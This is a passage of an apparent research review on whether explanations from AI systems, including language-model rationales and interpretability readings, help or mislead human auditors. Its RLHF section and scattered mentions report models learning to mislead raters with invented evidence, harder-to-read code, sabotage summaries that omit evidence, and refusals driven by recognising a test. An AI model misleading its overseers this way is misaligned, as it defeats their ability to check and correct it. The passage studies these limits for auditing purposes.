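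The second study kept the content of the explanation but changed its form. Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) and had to trace it through the maze by eye. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted. In an exploratory comparison, they did no better or worse than people who got no explanation. The written directions were accurate, but they didn't help because following them was tedious. This matters for auditors because most accounts of a model's internals are also prose that the reader must match to something else.

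The third study instead turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could well be above zero, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

Participants in the fourth study also overrelied less when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze than when they could earn one cent. By the formula above, if the AI is wrong one time in four, a reliable check is worth 12.5 cents at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one, which is too little to get most people to trace a path through a huge maze.

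The last study tried to measure the value of an explanation directly. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze without the highlighted path for 100 credits and with it for fewer. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward until people were roughly indifferent. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. This partly addresses the worry that the theory can explain anything, because it measures usefulness in a way that doesn't depend on how often people overrelied.

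Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal. The explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw, and the one for every right answer showed a path that proved it. By contrast, the highlighted words in a beer review don't prove whether the reviewer liked the beer. The experiments therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to find, but they don't show how often real explanations do that.

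*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only so far as it lets her verify that the AI's answer is correct. An accurate description of how the AI reached the answer isn't enough by itself. According to the paper, most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like, so better methods of explanation would help in only a few of them. Solving a maze is one such task, because checking a path is easier than finding one. A medical diagnosis is usually harder to verify, since no mark on an X-ray can prove that a patient has pneumonia.

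Fok's verifiability argument may go a little too far. The marks over the bones in Jabbour's trial couldn't confirm a diagnosis, but they could have revealed that the model was using bad evidence, and a clinician who noticed could have gone back to her own judgement. In practice the clinicians didn't recover from the bad advice, which fits Fok's pessimism. The two positions differ mainly in emphasis. The cost-benefit theory is that people check more when checking takes less effort, while the verifiability argument is that in most tasks explanations don't let people check the answer.

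Fok also distinguishes two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. One is by outcome, so accepting a wrong answer always counts as a mistake. The other is by strategy, meaning whether relying on the AI was sensible given what the person could know. An auditor who accepts a false label from a tool that is right 95% of the time may have followed a good strategy and been unlucky. Experiments usually measure overreliance by outcome, so they can make a reasonable strategy look careless.

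### When checking is very expensive

A clinician uses an explanation to check a diagnosis, but an auditor must check the explanation itself, because it is a claim about the model's internals. A longer and clearer explanation may be easier to read without being easier to check.

Some claims take much more effort to check than others. Auditors can look for a quoted line in the prompt in seconds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to run an experiment on the model's activations to test whether it had planned to rhyme on "rabbit", and nobody can directly check a claim about what a model believes. Both theories therefore predict that auditors will catch false quotations but miss many false claims about plans and beliefs, however well written the account is.

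Suppose that checking a feature label takes half an hour and that accepting a false one wastes four hours on average. An auditor who thinks that 20% of the labels are wrong should check, because she can expect to save 48 minutes, which is more than the check takes. If polished wording leads her to think that only 10% are wrong, the expected saving falls to 24 minutes, so she should skip the check and will miss errors she would otherwise have caught. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much polished wording changes an auditor's estimate. But the example shows how the fluency effects found in psychology experiments, even if small, could do more damage when checks take longer.

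An auditor who is about to rely on a claim in a safety verdict, however, has far more to lose than 50 cents, so she should be willing to spend days checking it. Her willingness to check won't help with labels she only skims or claims she can't test.

People who know the subject can also catch wrong advice without checking an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that used the same kind of display and an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always following it. When identifying birds in pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments they analyzed, pairs did better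 than either partner alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Auditors have few intuitions about activations, so if the pattern holds, they will be poor judges of which readings to doubt. But they know a lot about how language models behave, which could help them reject a reading that doesn't fit what the model did. The maze workers and hotel-review judges had no comparable second source of evidence, so their results may underestimate auditors' ability to spot wrong readings.

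## Are explanations written by language models more persuasive than informative?

A heat map or a list of weights leaves readers to work out for themselves why an AI's answer might be right. A language model can write out the reasons, and it can do this as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. When researchers asked ChatGPT why more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it wrote a confident paragraph supporting the false claim, although the true share is about half.

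### Reasons for right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 online workers in the US. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on a language model. They did not tell participants that four of the eight answers were wrong. Half the answers came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources.

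The questions were deliberately hard. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered any given one correctly, so participants' own hunches tended to favour the wrong answer. In the table, confidence is how sure participants were of their final answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
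|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. They also made people more confident in both cases. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about two thirds of the time after a bare answer, but only 28% of the time after an explanation, whether Theta was right or wrong. An auditor who reacted this way would stop investigating a false account as early as a true one.

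Sources, by contrast, made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still got most of these questions wrong. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible. That did little harm here because the links were real and mostly accurate, but a model can cite sources that don't support its claims.

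Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

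Kim and colleagues point out that these explanations give arguments for an answer and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. They are therefore more like an auditing agent's report than a reading of an activation.

### Wording and length

Theta's explanations contained facts that participants lacked, so it was sometimes reasonable to be swayed by them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of predictions when people could already see the relevant facts. They had 320 online workers judge either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The rest also read GPT-4o's explanation,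 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. The explanations also didn't clearly change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. But people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, which narrowly missed significance, and extremely persuasive ones had an even weaker effect.

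When prompted for extreme persuasion, GPT-4o used exaggerated and manipulative language, which readers seem to have noticed and which may have put them off. Neutral prose lacked these warning signs, and most accounts of a model's internals are written that way. An auditor who watches for exaggeration and manipulation could therefore miss the text most likely to sway her.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance on the AI occurred when it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations seemed to reduce this difference. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read either persuasive version, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

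The three styles produced explanations of roughly equal length, so length probably doesn't account for these results, though it can matter in other settings. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated language models' accuracy after reading their explanations, and that longer explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. A longer account of a model's internals also contains more claims to check, so it is usually more likely to include a false one.

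According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Ruth Cohen and colleagues found in another 2026 experiment that people recovered from an AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when they read its explanation, but 37.5% of the time when they saw only its estimated chance of being right. The first version of the paper presented this result, which became well known, as a "Persuasion Paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they kept both figures but reported that recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = 0.055). They also changed the title and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere. The original claim was too general, although a p-value just above 0.05 is little evidence that the effect is absent.

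The results for reasoning traces are even less favourable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026), both traces and explanations written after the answer made people accept more of a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Only showing arguments for and against the answer together made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Arguments for false headlines

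None of these researchers tried to make their explanations as misleading as possible, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They gave GPT-3, a much older model, true and false news headlines and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They called an explanation deceptive when the sentence contradicted the facts. The label describes the text rather than an intent to deceive, since GPT-3 was only completing a prompt.

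The experiment had 589 participants, each of whom rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw the AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. In the analysis of news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict, just as most of the harm to the clinicians reading X-rays came from the biased predictions, but the explanation made it considerably worse.

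Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't preregistered this comparison. The paper's title refers to this difference, which may arise simply because people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth. An honest explanation would then have had little left to change, while a deceptive one could have pushed the rating a long way in the other direction.

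The explanations were also less persuasive when their logic was faulty, meaning that the reasons wouldn't have supported the conclusion even if they had been true. This fits the finding that Theta's answers were less persuasive when they contradicted themselves. Readers can apparently make use of flaws that are visible in the text. But scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people, and an explanation can be logical while resting on an invented fact. A false account of an activation could easily have this flaw, and its reader would have to look outside the text to find the error.

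### A field experiment on screening proposals

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested explanations on people doing a real job, who had more reason to be careful than people guessing at trivia for a few dollars. MIT Solve, an organization that runs competitions for social ventures, had to decide which of 48 proposals to improve access to health care met its minimum standard for the next round. The 228 evaluators were 72 experts, affiliated with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 other volunteers. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

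GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to make decisions under two of three conditions: without seeing the recommendation, after seeing it alone, and after reading it with a written rationale.

The team's view of the results has changed a good deal since 2024. At first, they emphasized that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed its advice 12 points more often if they had read a rationale, but rationales made no difference when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. Experts were swayed as much as other evaluators. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* called the rationales particularly effective because people followed them more, although that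 is a benefit only if the advice is good.

People may rely on AI more when checking is hard, which would explain the difference between objective and subjective criteria. For example, an evaluator can look up whether a proposal includes a working prototype but not whether the idea is promising, so for the second question they have little to go on besides the AI's rationale.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports more worrying results. People who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than people who had no AI help. But adding rationales made people more likely to follow the recommendations without further improving their decisions.

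The newest version is more critical again. It compares the evaluators' decisions with an independent expert benchmark, according to the abstract of a November 2026 talk in the TECHNIS webinar series. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The evaluators and proposals are the same as before, so the change since 2025 presumably comes from how the team measured quality.

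Evaluators who read the rationales rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced (false negatives), because they were especially likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they also advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected (false positives). This is probably a bad tradeoff in a first round of screening, because later rounds can remove poor proposals but can't recover good ones that were already rejected.

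According to Okoone, a consultancy, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendations, with or without rationales, and 54% of the time when they had no AI help. If these figures are right, the rationales changed which recommendations people followed more than how often they followed them. A study that measured only overall agreement could have missed this effect.

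Wright quotes the researchers as saying that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and goes against it. Mouse tracking in the 2024 version gave a more hopeful result. People who engaged more with GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to read. Both findings could be true if a few people use a rationale to look for mistakes while most use it as a reason to stop looking. Alternatively, people may have clicked around more because they already disagreed.

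The "correct" answers in this experiment were the opinions of four experts, who could be wrong about which ventures will succeed. The experiment still resembles an audit more than a trivia task does, because busy people had to judge many uncertain cases and could inspect the underlying material. The closest parallel is a human auditor deciding which of an agent's leads to pursue, where it is hard to predict which errors rationales would increase. MIT Solve's evaluators were most easily persuaded by reasons to reject. If auditors also give extra weight to criticism, a well-written case against a harmless model would lead them to waste some days investigating it. If the evaluators were instead persuaded because rejecting a case let them move on, auditors would be too quick to accept a well-written reason for dismissing a real problem, which is far worse.

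### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because raters miss some errors, the method rewards answers that look correct, whether or not they are. A model's ratings can therefore improve either because it makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to notice.

Raising a model's ratings by making its answers more convincing may be much easier than making more of them correct. In an invented example, a model is wrong on 30% of questions, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an average approval of 68%. If more convincing wording raises approval of the wrong answers to 60%, the average rises to 74%. To gain as much by being right more often, the model would have to correct half its errors. Training reinforces whatever raises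 the ratings, whether it is honest or deceptive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made models more convincing but not more often correct. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a long passage, or its solutions to programming problems, were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by about 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. On the passages, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, their code became harder to read. Text can evidently become more convincing without becoming more fluent if its errors become harder to find.

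The models were from 2024, and their judges were short of time, which is when one would expect training on approval to go wrong. Raters with more time or better tools would reward fewer hidden errors. The experiments on Theta, incomes and headlines don't show how much RLHF contributes today, because none compared the same model before and after RLHF. Kim and colleagues do suggest that RLHF partly explains why chatbots justify their answers without being asked, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed responses.

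A natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in text, is rewarded when a second model can rebuild the activation from that text, so convincing a human reader earns it no reward. This may be why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the writing get worse as the explanations became more informative. An auditing agent, by contrast, is usually a chatbot, and its reports may well carry over habits that pleased human raters. Asking it to defend a report may not help much. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes research in which a model argued harder for its answer when professionals tried to check it.

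### Criterion and sensitivity

Kim's team published separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, so we can work out whether explanations changed people's sensitivity (d′) or their criterion (c). Here a hit means rejecting a wrong answer, a false alarm means rejecting a right one, and a higher c again means more reluctance to reject.

| Theta's response | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
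|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| All three | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, which is unsurprising because the researchers picked questions where intuition is misleading.

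Explanations raised c by about 0.25, whether or not Theta also gave sources. They raised d′ by 0.17 without sources and lowered it by 0.05 with them, but both changes are small enough to be chance. Adding sources to a bare answer raised d′ by 0.49, about three standard errors, and barely changed c. In this experiment, then, explanations were more persuasive than informative, and the opposite was true of sources. These figures average everyone's answers, so they could hide some people who read the explanations very well.

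A higher criterion was a mistake with Theta, which was wrong half the time, but it might have been sensible with a real chatbot. Before the main experiment, Kim's team watched 16 people answer easier questions by chatting with ChatGPT, whose first answer was right in 34 of 48 tasks. People ended up agreeing with 33 of those 34 answers and with 9 of 13 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 1.2. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that people can be fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones on ordinary questions and still miss most errors because they rarely object.

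The other experiments don't report enough to calculate either measure. Marusich's team found that people became less selective about when to follow the AI, which suggests that explanations can also lower sensitivity. That analysis was exploratory, and Theta's explanations had no such effect. One possible reason is that Theta's explanations supplied facts, which helped people recognize some right answers, while GPT-4o's only interpreted facts that people could already see.

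The same question arises for auditing agents. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models high-quality written explanations of another system's predictions. The explanations didn't improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence, as did text with no useful content. The explanations also made the models worse at flagging predictions on unfamiliar kinds of data. An agent that screens explanations before a human sees them may therefore need as much testing as the human.

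People can also decline to judge, which neither d′ nor c captures. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people on questions where they had ensured the AI's advice was wrong. With AI advice available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9% (Constantin, 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). Paying people for accuracy and penalizing errors restored some of their caution, but far from all of it. The experiments tested advice, not explanations, but auditors also have to choose whether to give a judgment when the evidence is thin. "Inconclusive" is often the correct verdict on a model's motives, and a ready-made answer may make it harder to give.

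## Which errors in an explanation do readers miss?

In most of the experiments so far, people decided whether to accept an AI's answer. Auditors also need to notice when the reasoning behind an answer is flawed, even if the answer is right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, since revised), Park, Deng and colleagues tested this with 800 online workers. Each worker saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Workers then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the AI with similar judgements.

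### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

The researchers checked a set of reasoning traces for errors, then left some clean and planted one flaw in each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed the meaning of such a sentence so that it contradicted the other steps. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the description.

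Suppose the picture shows a man pocketing a wallet from a café table while its owner stands at the counter. A trace with an omission might condemn the man without mentioning the owner. One with a contradiction might mention the owner and later say the wallet belonged to nobody. One with an invented detail might add a waiter who saw it happen.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
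| Clean | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The d′ calculation uses the 15.5% as the false alarm rate. Readers shown one flawed trace and one clean trace would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time at a d′ of 0.75 and about 86% of the time at a d′ of 1.5. Each worker judged only one trace, so the d′ values describe the group, not individual readers.

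People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the AI about as much as people who read a trace without flaws. Of those shown a trace with an omission, 27.5% missed it and also reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other two types of flaw.

Readers may have been more observant than the 39.4% suggests. Someone who noticed a gap might not call it "a factual or logical error". People also often leave out obvious steps, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have filled in the missing step without thinking of it as missing. In the café example, anyone who looks at the picture can see the owner.

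### AI judges

Park and colleagues asked six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same general question. The models also missed omissions most often. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. Even when the researchers ran the check five times on each trace in a smaller set, 58% of the omissions were never caught, whereas every contradiction was caught every time.

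Changing the instructions helped much more. The table shows how a judge's performance on omissions changed.

| Instructions to the judge | Omissions caught | False alarms on clean traces | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Definitions of the three flaws | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Directions to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

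Definitions made the judge far better at telling traces with omissions from clean ones. Directing it to look for missing premises mostly made it more likely to report errors. It reported them in half the clean traces and became worse at catching contradictions and invented details than with the definitions alone.

The human readers got only the general question, so a definition might have helped them too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In that study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance more than questions about what would happen if a step changed, although participants thought the second kind more helpful. But such questions work best when someone already suspects what kind of flaw to look for,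 and auditors often have no such suspicion.

Other AI graders also miss flaws, or at least don't penalize them. For *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted a different error in each of seven copies of a data science project and had seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, grade them. The original averaged 95%. The only error that substantially lowered the marks was a script that generated random numbers and attributed them to the US Geological Survey. Marks hardly changed when the researchers deleted an adjustment that the project's paper still reported. The graders may have noticed some of these errors and thought them minor, which would be fair for one, a broken reference to a table.

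Mathematical proofs can also look complete without being correct. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader that sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. It also rewarded sophisticated methods without checking that the conditions for using them held. The grader's marks were more than a point too low slightly more often than they were more than a point too high, so it wasn't simply lenient.

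### Verdict, tone and length

In a study by Park and colleagues, workers were much more likely to report an error when they saw a verdict that most people would reject. The scenarios came from a collection in which each has an agreed moral label, and half the workers saw a verdict that contradicted that label.

| Trace | Error reported, verdict matched the label | Error reported, verdict contradicted the label |
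|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Some of the 27% may have been right. Readers can reasonably suspect an error when careful reasoning about a moral question ends in a verdict that seems plainly wrong, and a "clean" explanation could still contain errors other than the three planted kinds. The labels are also disputable, since they record what annotators thought. These false alarms lower d′ for the whole set. For omissions, d′ was about 1.25 when the verdict matched the label and 0.56 when it didn't, though the first figure rests on only about four false alarms.

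Auditors could easily do the same. They would then scrutinize an explanation least when it confirms what they already believe about a model, and would miss more of its flaws.

The researchers also varied how confident each trace sounded by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "without doubt". In their statistical model, a confident tone lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with a neutral one, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.49), or about 0.61. With neutral wording, 47% of readers reported an error, so the model implies a rate of about 35% with confident wording, a drop of 12 percentage points. From a baseline of 15.5%, the same coefficient would mean a drop of only about 5 points.

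The observed drop was smaller than 12 points. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The statistical model allows the effect of tone to differ between kinds of trace, so the coefficient may apply only to clean traces, the model's reference point. The observed rates also mix clean and flawed traces, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. That would be a shift in criterion, like the one that easy reading seems to cause. But Park and colleagues found the largest drop for omissions, so a confident tone may also have made readers miss real flaws.

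Tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI. A survey of auditors' trust in a tool could therefore miss this effect.

There is much less evidence on length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge ChatGPT's responses to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. In seven of the responses, the researchers had left the reasoning sound but made the conclusion wrong. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They also accepted correct responses slightly more often when these were of medium length, so they weren't just more willing to object to medium-length responses.

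The study doesn't show that medium-length explanations are best, because it sorted 15 different responses by length rather than comparing short and long versions of the same response. Each group contained only a few flawed responses, and the medium group may have had the more obvious errors. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (13–42%, 36–71% and 17–49%) and should probably be wider, because the analysis didn't allow for some participants being better at the task than others. The longest response was also only 150 words, much shorter than a typical report from an auditing agent.

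These professionals missed many errors at every length. A wrong conclusion after sound steps is a kind of contradiction, and Park and colleagues' readers usually caught contradictions. In this study, some participants noticed that "there is a switch at the end", but participants generally accepted the conclusion.

### Students, marketers and peer reviewers

People find more errors when they can redo the work. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school-level maths problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a missing step, a contradiction or made-up information. Students who read the solutions as ordinary text correctly judged whether a solution was right 73.5% of the time and located the faulty step 66.1% of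 the time. But a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the first measure, so the study shows little about how well students told good solutions from bad ones.

An auditor who reads about a model's internals can't easily redo the work. The participants in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) were closer to this position. Ten marketing and sales professionals read descriptions of data analyses that an AI had carried out in code, but they didn't see the code. The researchers made sure the descriptions matched the code, so the flaws were in the analyses. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best at finding them.

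Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing elements. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales but left out some important ones, which nobody named. Most participants also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, although marketers know that holidays matter. The price range was in the instructions, so participants could compare it with what the AI had done, but they had to think of the missing variables and holidays themselves.

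Specialists miss many errors too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training them made little difference. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the omissions and poor descriptions in reports of clinical trials. These reviewers knew their subject and were looking for problems, so expertise and suspicion probably won't be enough to protect auditors.

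### How common omissions are

Readers' tendency to miss omissions matters more if models make them often. Park and colleagues had six models reason about moral scenarios and used GPT-5.2 to label the flaws in the models' reasoning traces. Omissions were the most common flaw, at roughly 56–68%. Park and colleagues report this as a share of all traces, but a later check of GPT-5.2's own traces found flaws of any kind in only 23% of them, so the higher figures are more plausible as a share of the flaws.

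Even 23% may be too high, since a judge given the same instructions reported flaws in 20% of traces known to be clean. The ranking of the three flaws is more believable than the rates, partly because omissions also seem common in medicine. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI-drafted notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commenting on AI summaries of patients' records complained more often of missing information than of invented information.

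Many omissions are harmless. When six physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for the cases where the AI had left something out, they left out the same item 58% of the time. But five of the six physicians who edited the AI's drafts removed a treatment the AI had invented, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

### Noticing what isn't there

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions, which are visible in the text, or invented details, which a reader can often check against the prompt or the picture. To spot an omission, a reader needs an independent idea of what the account should contain. The physicians who complained about missing information presumably had one, because they knew their patients or could open the full record. An auditor has no such record of everything that influenced a model.

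Researchers can detect omissions in an explanation by planting the fact that might be left out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a reason into a model's reasoning trace, such as a concern about how pseudoscientists use Einstein's name, and then asked the model why it had left Einstein out of its answer. Because the researchers knew the inserted reason, they could tell when a reply omitted it. In a real audit, a reader without that knowledge might find a vague or incomplete reply adequate.

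Auditors can sometimes find an omission by comparing two records. In the blackmail scenario, the activation readings showed a suspicion that the trace left out, and in the sabotage experiment, the agent's notes contained evidence that its summaries omitted. An auditor who read only the trace or only the summaries could not have seen these gaps. Comparison fails if both records leave out the same thing, which is quite possible when the same model wrote the summary and the notes.

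Any readable explanation leaves out most of what a model computes, so an auditor can't treat every gap as an error. An omission matters when the missing fact would change her conclusion. For example, an explanation that attributes a refusal to the request's harmfulness could be true but omit that the model refused partly because it had identified the request as a possible test. The auditor would then expect the model to refuse similar requests in ordinary use, and she might be wrong.

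## Do people understand a model better after reading an explanation of it?

An explanation that omits something important can leave an auditor expecting the wrong behaviour from a model. Researchers can test for this by changing the input and asking readers what the model will do. If readers predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation has what researchers call counterfactual simulatability. As before, g(x) is the model's answer to an input x. For a changed input x′,

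gain = P(prediction with the explanation = g(x′)) − P(prediction without it = g(x′))

Researchers can also plant a defect in a model and see whether readers find it, or at least refuse to approve the model. This test and the prediction test can give different results. The people who best predicted the output of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment-price model were no better than others at catching its absurd price.

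Readers can also do well on the prediction test without understanding the model. If the model is usually right, a reader who knows the right answer can often predict the model's answer. An explanation could therefore improve readers' predictions just by teaching them about the subject.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the prediction test to 28 student volunteers. Each student saw a yes/no question that takes some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and the answer given by a "robot", which was GPT-4. The student then saw a follow-up question, rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out the robot's answer to it, and predicted that answer. In a second phase, students also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

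With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

Hong and Roth used seven types of follow-up questions. They built four by changing what a question states or takes for granted, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. For the other three, they asked language models to write follow-ups whose answers a person could confidently guess.

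| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | The animal that might make a good pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
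| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

Students did worse than chance when the follow-up question reversed an assumption. The instructions had suggested that opposite conditions often mean opposite answers, and GPT-4 may have kept its first answer more often than students expected.

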